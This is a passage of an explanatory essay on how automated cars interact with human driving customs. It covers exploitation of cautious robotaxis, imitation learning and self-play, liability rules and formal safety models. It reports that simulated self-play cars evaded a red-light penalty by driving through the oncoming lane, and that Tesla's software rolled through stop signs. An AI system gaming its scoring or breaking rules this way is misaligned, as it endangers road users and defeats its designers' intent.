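We would expect a share above one half even without any mismatch, so the early Californian pattern does not show that one exists. A low total does not rule one out either, since the cars in the last column still crash far less often than people do. Exposure can distort the share further, because driverless taxis spend much of their time in dense, slow city traffic, where low-speed bumps from behind are common. Reporting rules can distort it too, because companies must report minor scrapes that private drivers often settle between themselves.

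A better test would compare how often per mile other drivers rear-end automated and human-driven cars on the same streets at the same times of day. It would also examine the seconds before each collision. A car hit while waiting in a queue at a red light was probably just unlucky. If collisions cluster where automated cars stop and people would have kept going, mismatch is the better explanation. Even this test would miss most of the trouble described here, because neither the school-bus violations nor the incidents on Highway 101 and Interstate 280 led to a collision.

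## Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

The drivers who kept Google's test car waiting at the four-way stop probably did not know that software was driving it. If people can recognise an automated car and know that it will always give way, they have a reason to go first every time. The same applies to pedestrians, merging drivers and cyclists.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of a journal article that appeared in print in 2018, applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The pedestrian's payoff comes first, and one unit is the value of avoiding a short wait.

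| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

As at the gap between parked cars, there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one side goes and the other gives way. Suppose the pedestrian thinks the car will keep going with probability *q*. Crossing is then worth (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* on average and waiting is worth 0, so crossing is better only if *q* is below 1 in 1,001. A 1 in 500 chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone is enough to make the pedestrian wait. Millard-Ball gives roughly this explanation for why pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority.

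If the car is certain to stop, *q* is zero and the pedestrian should always cross. Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like and automated cars barely move. The prediction applies only where a car has room to brake, since even an automated car can't stop instantly.

The model assumes that people weigh risks in this way, but some evidence suggests they do not. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models and found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. But Millard-Ball's conclusion doesn't depend on equilibrium reasoning, because people only have to learn from experience that stepping out is safe.

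### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Drivers play a similar game when they change lanes. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looks for exploitation in 25,906 nine-second recordings that Waymo's cars made on highways and main roads. The recordings include 706 cases of a person cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of another human driver nearby. For each case, the study measures the gap between the back of the car moving in and the front of the car behind it.

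Vehicles cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. Cut-ins ahead of the Waymo tended to happen at higher speeds, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were then 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so the speed of traffic does not explain the difference.

The effect is small. At the typical speed of a cut-in ahead of the Waymo, two metres is about 0.14 seconds of travel. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The shortest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo: 9.1% of gaps there were under five metres, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers. If drivers were counting on the Waymo to brake, we would expect more gaps this short.

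Alhuraish and colleagues also see the speed of the drivers who cut in as a sign of exploitation. These drivers were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven car. But in 91% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo the gap was not closing, and a driver who is pulling away from the car behind can safely leave a shorter gap. Matching on the speed of the car behind does not correct for this.

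Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's longer following distance could also produce this result, even if drivers did not intend to exploit it. The recordings show which gaps drivers took but not which they turned down, so the two groups may have chosen from different gaps. The measurements also seem to contain an error. The median smallest distance during lane changes ahead of the Waymo is 12.10 metres, which is longer than the median gap at the moment of entry, and the paper's definitions make that impossible.

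The counts also don't show whether people cut in front of the Waymo more often than in front of other cars, because each recording has one Waymo and many human drivers. The results could reflect either mild exploitation or people driving normally around a car that leaves more room.

### Marked and unmarked cars

A better test keeps the driving the same and changes only what people believe about the car. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on a quiet road in the Netherlands. One professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius on every run. On some runs the car carried a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see.

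The 18 participants, all men, waited at the roadside in their own cars as the Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. The gaps they chose were significantly shorter when the car was marked. They also left less room when they moved back in after overtaking the marked car, but they followed the Prius at about the same distance whether or not it was marked.

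Before the last three runs with the marked car, the researchers told each participant in a short text either that the car was cautious and good at predicting other road users or that it could miss things. Just after reading the favourable description, participants indicated significantly shorter gaps, averaging 7.6 seconds compared with 8.8 seconds beforehand. The unfavourable description made no significant difference.

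This is fairly good evidence that a label alone can change what drivers consider safe. However, the participants only gestured and did not pull out, and the researchers had shown them pictures of the two versions, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

Other experiments found no exploitation. *In the driver's mind* (2024), a driving simulator study, found that people were equally willing to overtake whether the oncoming car was automated or driven by a person. The paper suggests that shorter gaps appear mainly in studies that tell participants how the automated car behaves. That does not fully explain the Dutch result, because Soni and colleagues found shorter gaps before they gave anyone a description. The danger may also matter, since misjudging an overtake can cause a head-on crash.

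An average could hide an effect if people react to automated vehicles in different ways. Soni and colleagues describe a Chinese test with ten drivers in which people who believed in automated cars followed them more closely and sceptics stayed further back. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour, but in different ways. In interviews for *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), many cyclists said they had treated the driverless vehicle like any other car, and some said they had been more careful around it. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews a disagreement among researchers, some of whom attribute drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology rather than to how the car drives.

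These studies do not support the claim that people generally bully automated cars. They suggest that people act on their beliefs about the machine, and most participants had little experience to base them on. Exploitation could therefore grow as people learn how reliably these cars give way.

### How cut-ins affect traffic flow

Even polite cut-ins are a problem for flow smoothing, because they use up the controlled car's buffer. Suppose a controlled car is travelling at 40 km/h with a gap of 22 metres, or about two seconds. A driver cuts in 7.6 metres ahead of it, the median distance in the Waymo recordings, which shortens the gap by about 14 metres. If the controlled car drives 1 m/s slower than the car now ahead, it needs about 14 seconds to restore the gap, and everyone behind it has to slow down too.

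Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, modelled what happens when many drivers do this deliberately. In the model, a driver considering a cut-in is certain that an automated car behind would brake, but expects a human driver to hold their speed. A driver trying to maximise speed while avoiding danger and effort therefore accepts a 12-metre gap in front of an automated car, but wants 23 metres in front of a human driver.

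Song then treats each forced entry as taking up extra road space until the disturbance fades, which makes traffic behave as if it were denser. Exploitation requires a person to cut in and a machine to give way, so with random mixing its frequency is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the machines' share of cars. This product is 0.16 at a share of 20%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so the damage is greatest when the two kinds of car are about equally common.

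In the simulation, capacity fell by 7%, from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour, when half the vehicles were automated. It was lowest at a share near 45% and exceeded the level for all-human traffic only above 85%. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the gain in capacity came late for a different reason, a shortage of equipped pairs, and the two effects could add up.

The shape of this curve is more believable than the size of the loss. Song assumes that automated cars always yield and that every driver knows it, so the model estimates the loss that exploitation would cause but doesn't show whether exploitation happens. The loss also depends on how long each disturbance lasts. Song assumes 20 seconds, and the loss ranges from about 1% at 5 seconds to 9% at 25 seconds.

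The flow simulation also assumes more exploitation than the model of the driver predicts. It counts gaps between 10 and 30 metres as exploitable, instead of those between 12 and 23. At 30 cars per kilometre, Song's formula for the distribution of gaps puts 36% of all gaps in the wider range and 21% in the narrower one. Real drivers also seem to distinguish less between machines and human drivers than Song's simulated drivers do. The simulated drivers accept a gap about half as long in front of a machine as in front of a human driver, while the median gap ahead of the Waymo was only about a fifth shorter. The comparison is rough because one figure is a minimum and the other a median, but it suggests that the real loss today is smaller than 7%.

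### Does automation weaken the custom of taking turns?

People who exploit a machine may still be considerate towards one another. It would be more serious if automation made people stop cooperating among themselves. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, with 150 pairs of people who drove small robot cars over the internet.

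The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each player could stay on the road or swerve off it. Swerving cut the car's speed by 75%. A player earned up to $1.50 a round, with less for arriving later and nothing for crashing. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

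The researchers compared four kinds of car. The first gave players no help except a warning when another car was close. The second had autobraking, which stopped the car once at a fixed distance from an obstacle and then let the player decide what to do. The third had autosteering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment if neither player had turned. The fourth had both systems.

The table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

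| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Autobraking and autosteering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Autobraking also made players more likely to give way. Without messages, one player gave way to the other in 48.6% of rounds with autobraking, compared with 34.6% without assistance and 4.7% with autosteering. Autobraking gave players time to work out what the other would do. With autosteering, players drove faster, rarely sent messages, and in about 96% of cases had not swerved by the time the warning came.

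Autosteering removes the main reason to take turns. Reaching the goal unobstructed is worth *b*, and swerving reduces that payoff by *c*. Two players who both go straight normally crash and get nothing. With autosteering, they each get *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the reduction from the automatic swerve. If *c*\* is no greater than *c*, going straight is at least as good as swerving whatever the other player does.

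This may not have made the players worse off. Those with autosteering earned more than players in any other condition, including pairs who successfully took turns. When messages were available, players averaged 65.4 cents a round with autosteering and 55.8 cents without assistance. Players with autosteering also crashed less. Losing a custom that exists to prevent collisions may do no harm when something else prevents them.

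The combined system better tests whether automation damages a custom people still need. Its automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so players could have earned the most by taking turns. They hardly ever did, even with messages. This suggests that autosteering discouraged cooperation for reasons beyond the payoffs, perhaps because players no longer saw avoiding each other as a shared problem. However, each condition had only 15 pairs, so a few cooperative pairs could change these percentages considerably.

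Shirado and colleagues also switched autosteering off after five rounds for 15 pairs. These players did not give way significantly more often in the last five rounds than if they had kept autosteering. The effect may persist, but these pairs had never established a custom of taking turns, and five rounds gave them little time to start one. The experiment cannot show whether drivers who have taken turns for decades would lose the habit.

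In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 new pairs of players. They found that greater realism encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but that the self-interest associated with autosteering outweighed this effect. The result makes it less likely that the original finding came from players treating the task as a video game. But all these players had the assistance themselves, so neither experiment tests whether meeting other people's driverless cars makes someone less considerate.

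### What it would cost to discourage exploitation

The most direct remedy is firmer driving. Song proposes that automated cars keep gaps of less than 12 metres in busy merging areas and sometimes refuse to let a driver in. This would use up the buffer that calms traffic waves. It would also be dangerous at speed, since a car covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds at 108 km/h, the speed Song uses for free-flowing traffic. A milder option is for the car to hold its speed when it has priority and there is still time to stop. This would have smaller drawbacks but deter fewer people. Breaking the law to drive more firmly raises separate problems.

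Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers cannot count on them to yield. This might work for lane changes, where a driver who guesses wrong usually just has to wait. It is much harder to justify with pedestrians. In the crossing game above, the car would deter people only if it kept going in more than about one in 1,000 encounters, and a pedestrian who stepped out then could die. Pretending that the car might not stop would work only until people noticed that it always did. Varied behaviour also makes a car harder to predict for people who have no wish to exploit it.

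Enforcement changes people's incentives instead. Millard-Ball mentions removing crossings, putting up fences and penalising jaywalking more strictly, and Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds making pedestrians liable for collisions. These measures would keep cars moving by restricting people on foot, including many who never take advantage of the cars' caution. Cities could instead accept that pedestrians have the advantage and keep cars out of busy centres, which Millard-Ball presents as an opportunity. Passengers would then face slower journeys, which could discourage people from adopting automated cars, according to UC Santa Cruz's account of his work.

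### Should automated cars be recognisable?

People can single out automated cars to exploit only if they can recognise them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that Millard-Ball's argument depends on this, and that pedestrians who are unsure who is driving may wait. Suppose automated cars always stop for a pedestrian and human drivers fail to stop one time in 100. With the payoffs used earlier, a pedestrian who cannot tell the cars apart is better off waiting unless more than about 90% of cars are automated.

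Hiding which cars are automated can make traffic less safe. In *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human…*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) had 95 people in a driving simulator pull out at T-junctions into traffic that included automated cars, which drove either defensively or aggressively. When people could recognise the automated cars, they left larger gaps in front of aggressive ones than in front of defensive ones. When they could not, they accepted smaller gaps in traffic with aggressive automated cars than in traffic with defensive ones.

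Firm driving therefore deterred close merges only when people knew which cars to expect it from. A disguised car that drives firmly could be the most dangerous, because people may pull out closer to it even though it is less willing to make room. A police officer or a nervous cyclist would also be unable to adjust to a disguised machine that may misread them. A visible label makes an always-yielding car easier to exploit, but it can also help a firmer car earn a reputation for holding its place.

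## How can a machine learn human customs, and which should it refuse to copy?

A driverless car follows a custom only if its designers write it into the software or the software learns it. Nobody can write down every custom, so researchers have tried practice in simulation, imitation of recorded driving, and mixtures of the two. Software that learns from people also learns illegal customs, such as rolling through stop signs, and somebody has to decide whether the car should follow them.

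### Why practice with copies can fail

In self-play, a learning system practises with or against copies of itself. This produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a strategy that is in equilibrium against its own copy is safe against any opponent. This is not true of driving. In the side-of-the-road game, two copies settle on left or right with equal ease and score perfectly with each other either way, but copies that settle on the left will crash in France, where people drive on the right.

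In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated cars to move around a grid. Each car gained 1 point for every destination it reached and lost 5 for hitting another car. The researchers repeated the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the cars learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. A car did well among its own training partners and worse among cars from a run with the other convention.

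Richer tasks allow far more conventions. In a second game, a speaker used any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so two systems that train separately will almost never share a language. A high score in self-play is therefore poor evidence of how well a system will work with people, unless the task has only one good solution.

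### Imitating recorded driving

The simplest way for a machine to learn a human convention is to copy it. Engineers record what drivers saw and did, train a network to predict what a driver does from what the driver sees, and then let the network drive. Recordings from France show people keeping right, so a network trained on them keeps right too.

The weakness of this method, known as behavioural cloning, is that small errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner's first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a network chooses an action ten times a second and errs on average once in 1,000 choices. If it recovers at once from each error, it will make an average of one bad choice in a 100-second drive. If it never recovers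 from its first error, it will spend an average of about 37 seconds off course.

In DAgger, the 2010 paper's remedy, the learner drives, and an expert then says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner got into. These answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. This is awkward for human experts, who have to judge how they would have steered without having control of the car.

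Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that 30 million examples were not enough for Waymo's network to handle complex situations, so they added artificially disturbed driving to the data and penalised undesirable events such as collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning, and failures in the hardest scenarios fell by over 38%. In *LEAD* (2025), the imitation-trained driver still performed worse than the expert it copied, and the paper attributes much of the remaining gap to compounding errors. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) warns that accurate predictions on recorded data do not show that a system can drive.

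Even perfect imitation would have a drawback. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the learner reproduces what the demonstrator did, which may differ from what the demonstrator was trying to do. A network trained on recordings of people rolling through stop signs learns to roll through them too.

### Anchoring self-play to a little human driving

Self-play teaches a system to drive competently, but chance determines which convention it learns. A small sample of human behaviour shows which convention people follow, but doesn't contain enough information to teach driving. Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two methods by letting their cars practise together as before, while also rewarding them for choosing the actions in a small sample from the group they would later join. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough for the cars to learn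 to drive on the side of the road that group used. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a good driver.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to real roads in simulation:

1. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving from Waymo's public data.
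2. They froze that network and used it as an anchor.
3. They trained a new driver by self-play, rewarding it for reaching its destination and penalising it whenever its choice of actions moved away from the anchor's.

They then tested the drivers on 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, each nine seconds long. In one test, all the other vehicles replayed the movements that Waymo had recorded. In the other, the same software drove every car.

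| | Reached destination among replayed traffic | Collided with replayed traffic | Collided among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play alone | 67.4% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Anchored self-play | 76.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

The driver trained by self-play alone crashed three times as often among recorded human drivers as among copies of itself. Anchoring nearly halved its collisions with recorded traffic. A driver trained only by imitation did as well on collisions as the anchored one, but reached its destination less than half the time. The test exaggerates the danger because replayed cars follow their recorded paths even when the simulated car is in the way, while live drivers would often brake.

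Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with far more practice, about 63 years of simulated driving. Among replayed traffic, the controlled car was at fault in a collision 2.1% of the time with self-play alone and 0.7% with a 30-minute anchor. The rate was 1.6% for a leading imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings. The anchored cars also left longer gaps, gave way more at junctions and averaged 6.4 seconds per trip instead of 3.8.

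Anchoring also made the cars leave the road more often, which the headline figure does not show. This happened in 1.4% of trips, up from 0.6%, so the share completed without any collision or road departure hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored cars had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1 to 2.8%. Nobody tested these cars with live drivers.

The sample may also include driving that wasn't human. Both studies took it from the vehicle that carried the sensors, because its recorded movements are the most accurate, and that vehicle belonged to Waymo's self-driving fleet. The papers treat its movements as human driving, but if software was in control for some of the recordings, the anchor includes some of the software's habits as well as people's.

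### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Sometimes a designer has no recordings of the people or machines that a system will meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to train systems that avoid arbitrary choices. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they pay more, but a stranger can't know which. If both players pick among the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so two players who both choose it for that reason get 0.9 every time.

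In each round of practice, Other-play randomly renames everything that can be renamed without changing the game, separately for each partner. A private code such as "always the third lever" therefore stops working, and only strategies that still work after the renaming score well.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. Systems trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with systems from separate training runs. One had learned to hint at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average with unfamiliar partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the systems also practised predicting which cards were playable. Twenty members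 of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with a system trained by other-play and 9.15 with one trained by self-play.

Other-play has limits even in theory. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that it can produce several equally good but incompatible strategies, with no consistent way to choose among them. In driving, left and right are mirror images, so a system that practises with randomly mirrored partners cannot learn which side of the road to use. At best it learns something that works in both cases, such as slowing down and waiting. This is useful in situations no custom covers, but where people already have a convention, a few observations of it are more useful.

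### Estimating how selfish another driver is

Drivers who share a convention still differ in how willingly they let others in. Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes a person by an angle φ, and assumes that the person tries to maximise

own reward × cos φ + other person's reward × sin φ

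At 0° the driver cares only about their own journey, and at 45° they give the other person's journey equal weight. A negative angle means they would accept a worse journey themselves to slow the other person down.

Suppose that letting a car merge delays a driver by one second and saves the merging driver three. A driver who weights their own time by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ will prefer to let the car in if 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true for angles between about 18° and 90°. A driver who closes the gap probably has a smaller angle. The software predicts what drivers with various angles would do, gives more weight to the angles that best match the real driver's behaviour, and plans its own move accordingly. On recordings of motorway merges, estimating the angle in this way cut the error in predicting drivers' paths by about 25%.

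An estimate of this kind helps a car work out who goes first when interests conflict, but it can be wrong about a driver's motives, because someone who fails to open a gap may be selfish or may not have seen the indicator. A car could also use the estimate to pick out generous drivers and push in ahead of them, so designers have to decide how much weight its software gives to other people's time.

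### Self-play at very large scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that driving software could learn without human examples. A team at Apple trained one network on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days. It beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests, two of them built from recordings of real traffic. The researchers varied each simulated driver's priorities, so the network practised among cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic.

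The software never saw a person drive, but people still supplied the most important conventions. The simulator's map showed the direction of each lane, and the scoring rewarded cars for following it and penalised them for crossing a red light, so which side of the road to drive on was settled before training started. The well-known figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In that test the same network drove every vehicle, with settings that put safety first, so the figure measures how well the system drives among copies of itself.

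An attempt to reproduce the work shows that software can fail to learn a convention that the scoring leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with no penalty for crossing the line at a give-way or stop sign. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided. But in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of the human rule. When the researchers hid the lines from the software, its behaviour changed in only one case. The cars had learned a reliable way to avoid one another, but a human driver on the side road would have misread it.

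Some cars in Tartu also avoided the penalty for running a red light by going round the line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only in the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding penalties or human examples, since they could not find a general formula for whether a car has properly given way. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Apple's and much less practice, which may explain some of the failures. These differences are unlikely to explain why the cars did not learn the human priority rule, because nothing in the training favoured it.

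A later paper, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), moved closer to real cars by training systems on simulated camera images instead of exact positions. It reports that the skills carried over to real-world images after some adaptation. This work deals with how a car sees and leaves open which conventions it learns.

### Waymo's model of a human driver

Waymo also uses a model of human behaviour, but as a benchmark for its own software. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful, competent person would try to avoid a crash. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that the company likened ReD to a behavioural crash dummy.

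An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represents a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON and Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal collisions that someone else had started. In the 16 conflicts that Waymo's software entered, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo's researchers tested both the software and the model. The result concerns emergencies, in which nearly everyone agrees on the goal, so a car could outperform NIEON in all of them and still misread a hand wave or hold up traffic at a four-way stop.

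### Software that rolled through stop signs

The cars in Tartu generally stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming. Many people drive the same way, and Tesla once programmed its cars to do it.

Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA describes a "rolling stop" feature in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if all of these held:

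- It detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- It had a clear enough view.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla removed the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. NHTSA objected that entering a junction without stopping can increase the risk of a crash, and state laws require a full stop.

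Tesla's conditions were stricter than those many people apply, so if the feature was wrong, the reason can't be that Tesla copied people carelessly. This makes the case a good test of whether a machine should copy the custom at all.

Waymo has moved towards human custom more cautiously. In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's cars had become noticeably less timid, and a manager at the company, Chris Ludwick, said it wanted them to be "confidently assertive". Passive cars had been disrupting traffic in busy parts of San Francisco. Assertive driving of this kind is mostly legal, since a car may take its turn promptly or move into a big enough gap. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, though nobody has shown that the more assertive driving caused it.

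### Who answers for a driverless car's offence?

The San Bruno officers stopped the car but could not write a ticket, because California then issued tickets for moving offences to human drivers. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

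The statute sets no fine for the offence itself. The department can instead put pressure on companies through its power over permits, which it used in November 2026 to ban Waymo from freeways. This arguably suits a fleet better than fines do. A fine of a few hundred dollars may change how one person drives, but a company could treat it as a running cost. The regulator can see from a record of notices that the same software keeps making the same mistake.

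Other places assign responsibility differently. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the driver for the purposes of traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The Act's safety principles must be at least as demanding as the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". People could still argue about which customs that standard allows, since many careful and competent drivers exceed the speed limit a little.

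### Should a machine break the law when everyone else does?

The argument for copying people is that it makes a machine predictable. In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov of Google's self-driving project told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph, because driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic could be dangerous. If a car keeps to the limit while traffic in the next lane moves 8 km/h faster, with 20 cars per kilometre, about 160 cars an hour will pass it. Some drivers behind it will also change lanes to get by, and each lane change carries some risk.

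The evidence that slower cars are less safe is weaker than this argument suggests. David Solomon's well-known 1964 American study found that cars travelling much faster or much slower than average crashed more often. Critics replied that many of the slow cars had been slowing down to turn. In 2001, Kloeden and colleagues compared crashed cars with others on Australian rural roads, leaving out such manoeuvres, and found no extra risk in travelling below the average speed. Higher speed also makes any crash worse.

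Predictability is a poor defence of the rolling stop. A driver behind may expect the car in front to roll, but is also moving slowly and should be able to stop. The main benefit of rolling is a few seconds saved, and any added risk falls partly on pedestrians and cyclists the sensors have missed.

The main argument against copying human customs is scale. A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes that choice for one junction, but a company that programs its cars to do so makes it for every stop sign they reach. Waymo's cars give about 51,000 rides a day in California. If each ride passed five stop signs and rolling through one injured someone once in ten million times, the policy would cause an injury about every 39 days.

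Human drivers who rolled through as many stop signs would injure at least as many people, as a defender of the custom can point out. But the company chose the rule in advance, could estimate the harm it would do and could change it in a day. People who delegate a choice to a company can reasonably ask it to justify that choice in public, which they can't ask of thousands of separate drivers.

Machines could also entrench a bad custom. If automated cars roll through stop signs, rolling becomes more common, and the next generation of software may learn from recordings that include those cars. Machines could also make a bad custom less common. Tesla ended its cars' rolling stops with one update, while decades of police enforcement have not ended them among human drivers.

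These arguments support copying customs that help people coordinate and that the law allows or does not address, such as edging forward to claim a turn after a full stop. They count against copying lapses that mainly save time. The choice is harder when obeying the rule would block the road. For example, when a delivery van stops in a lane beside a solid centre line, people drive round it if the way is clear. A written exception to the law would be better than leaving each company to judge for itself, because police, other drivers and rival companies would all know what to expect.

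### Writing custom into rules that a computer can check

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a way to do some of this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns five pieces of common sense into mathematics:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something others give you, so do not take it by force.
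- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, a car must keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably can:

safe gap = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *r* is the follower's response time. The follower might accelerate at up to *a* before responding and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. A car that cuts in must leave at least this gap behind it. If another driver cuts in too close, that driver is to blame, but the automated car must still restore the gap.

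The rules allow firm driving, since a car may merge into any gap that passes the test, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the gap passed. But custom still affects the rules through the values chosen for their parameters. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and another, going 7 km/h faster, cuts in ahead. With a response time of half a second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 19 metres. If the follower can be relied on to brake just as hard as the car ahead, *b* is also 8 m/s² and the safe gap falls to about 5 metres. The median gap that people left when cutting in ahead of Waymo's cars was 7.58 metres, which passes only with the higher value of *b*.

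The value of *b* cannot be derived mathematically. With a strict value, ordinary human merging counts as reckless and the automated car drops back each time it happens, while a lenient value allows the custom along with its risk. IEEE 2846 (2022), an engineering standard that grew partly out of this work, lists the assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users but doesn't set their values, so companies and regulators still have to agree on how hard a reasonable driver brakes.

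## What changes when machines become common?

While automated cars are few, nearly everyone they meet is human, so it makes sense for them to follow human conventions. That reason weakens as their share of traffic grows. People may eventually do better by adopting the machines' way of driving, and machines that mostly meet one another may gain little from following human conventions. Road capacity and the growth of stop-and-go waves change gradually with the share of machines, but a convention can hold steady for years and then change quickly.

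### The tipping point

Imagine a group that follows an old convention and newcomers who arrive with a different one. When two people meet, each gains *a* if both follow the old convention, *b* if both follow the new one, and nothing if they follow different ones. If a share *s* of the people someone meets use the new convention, the old one pays that person (1 − *s*)*a* on average and the new one pays *sb*. Switching is worthwhile when *sb* is greater than (1 − *s*)*a*, or

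*s* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

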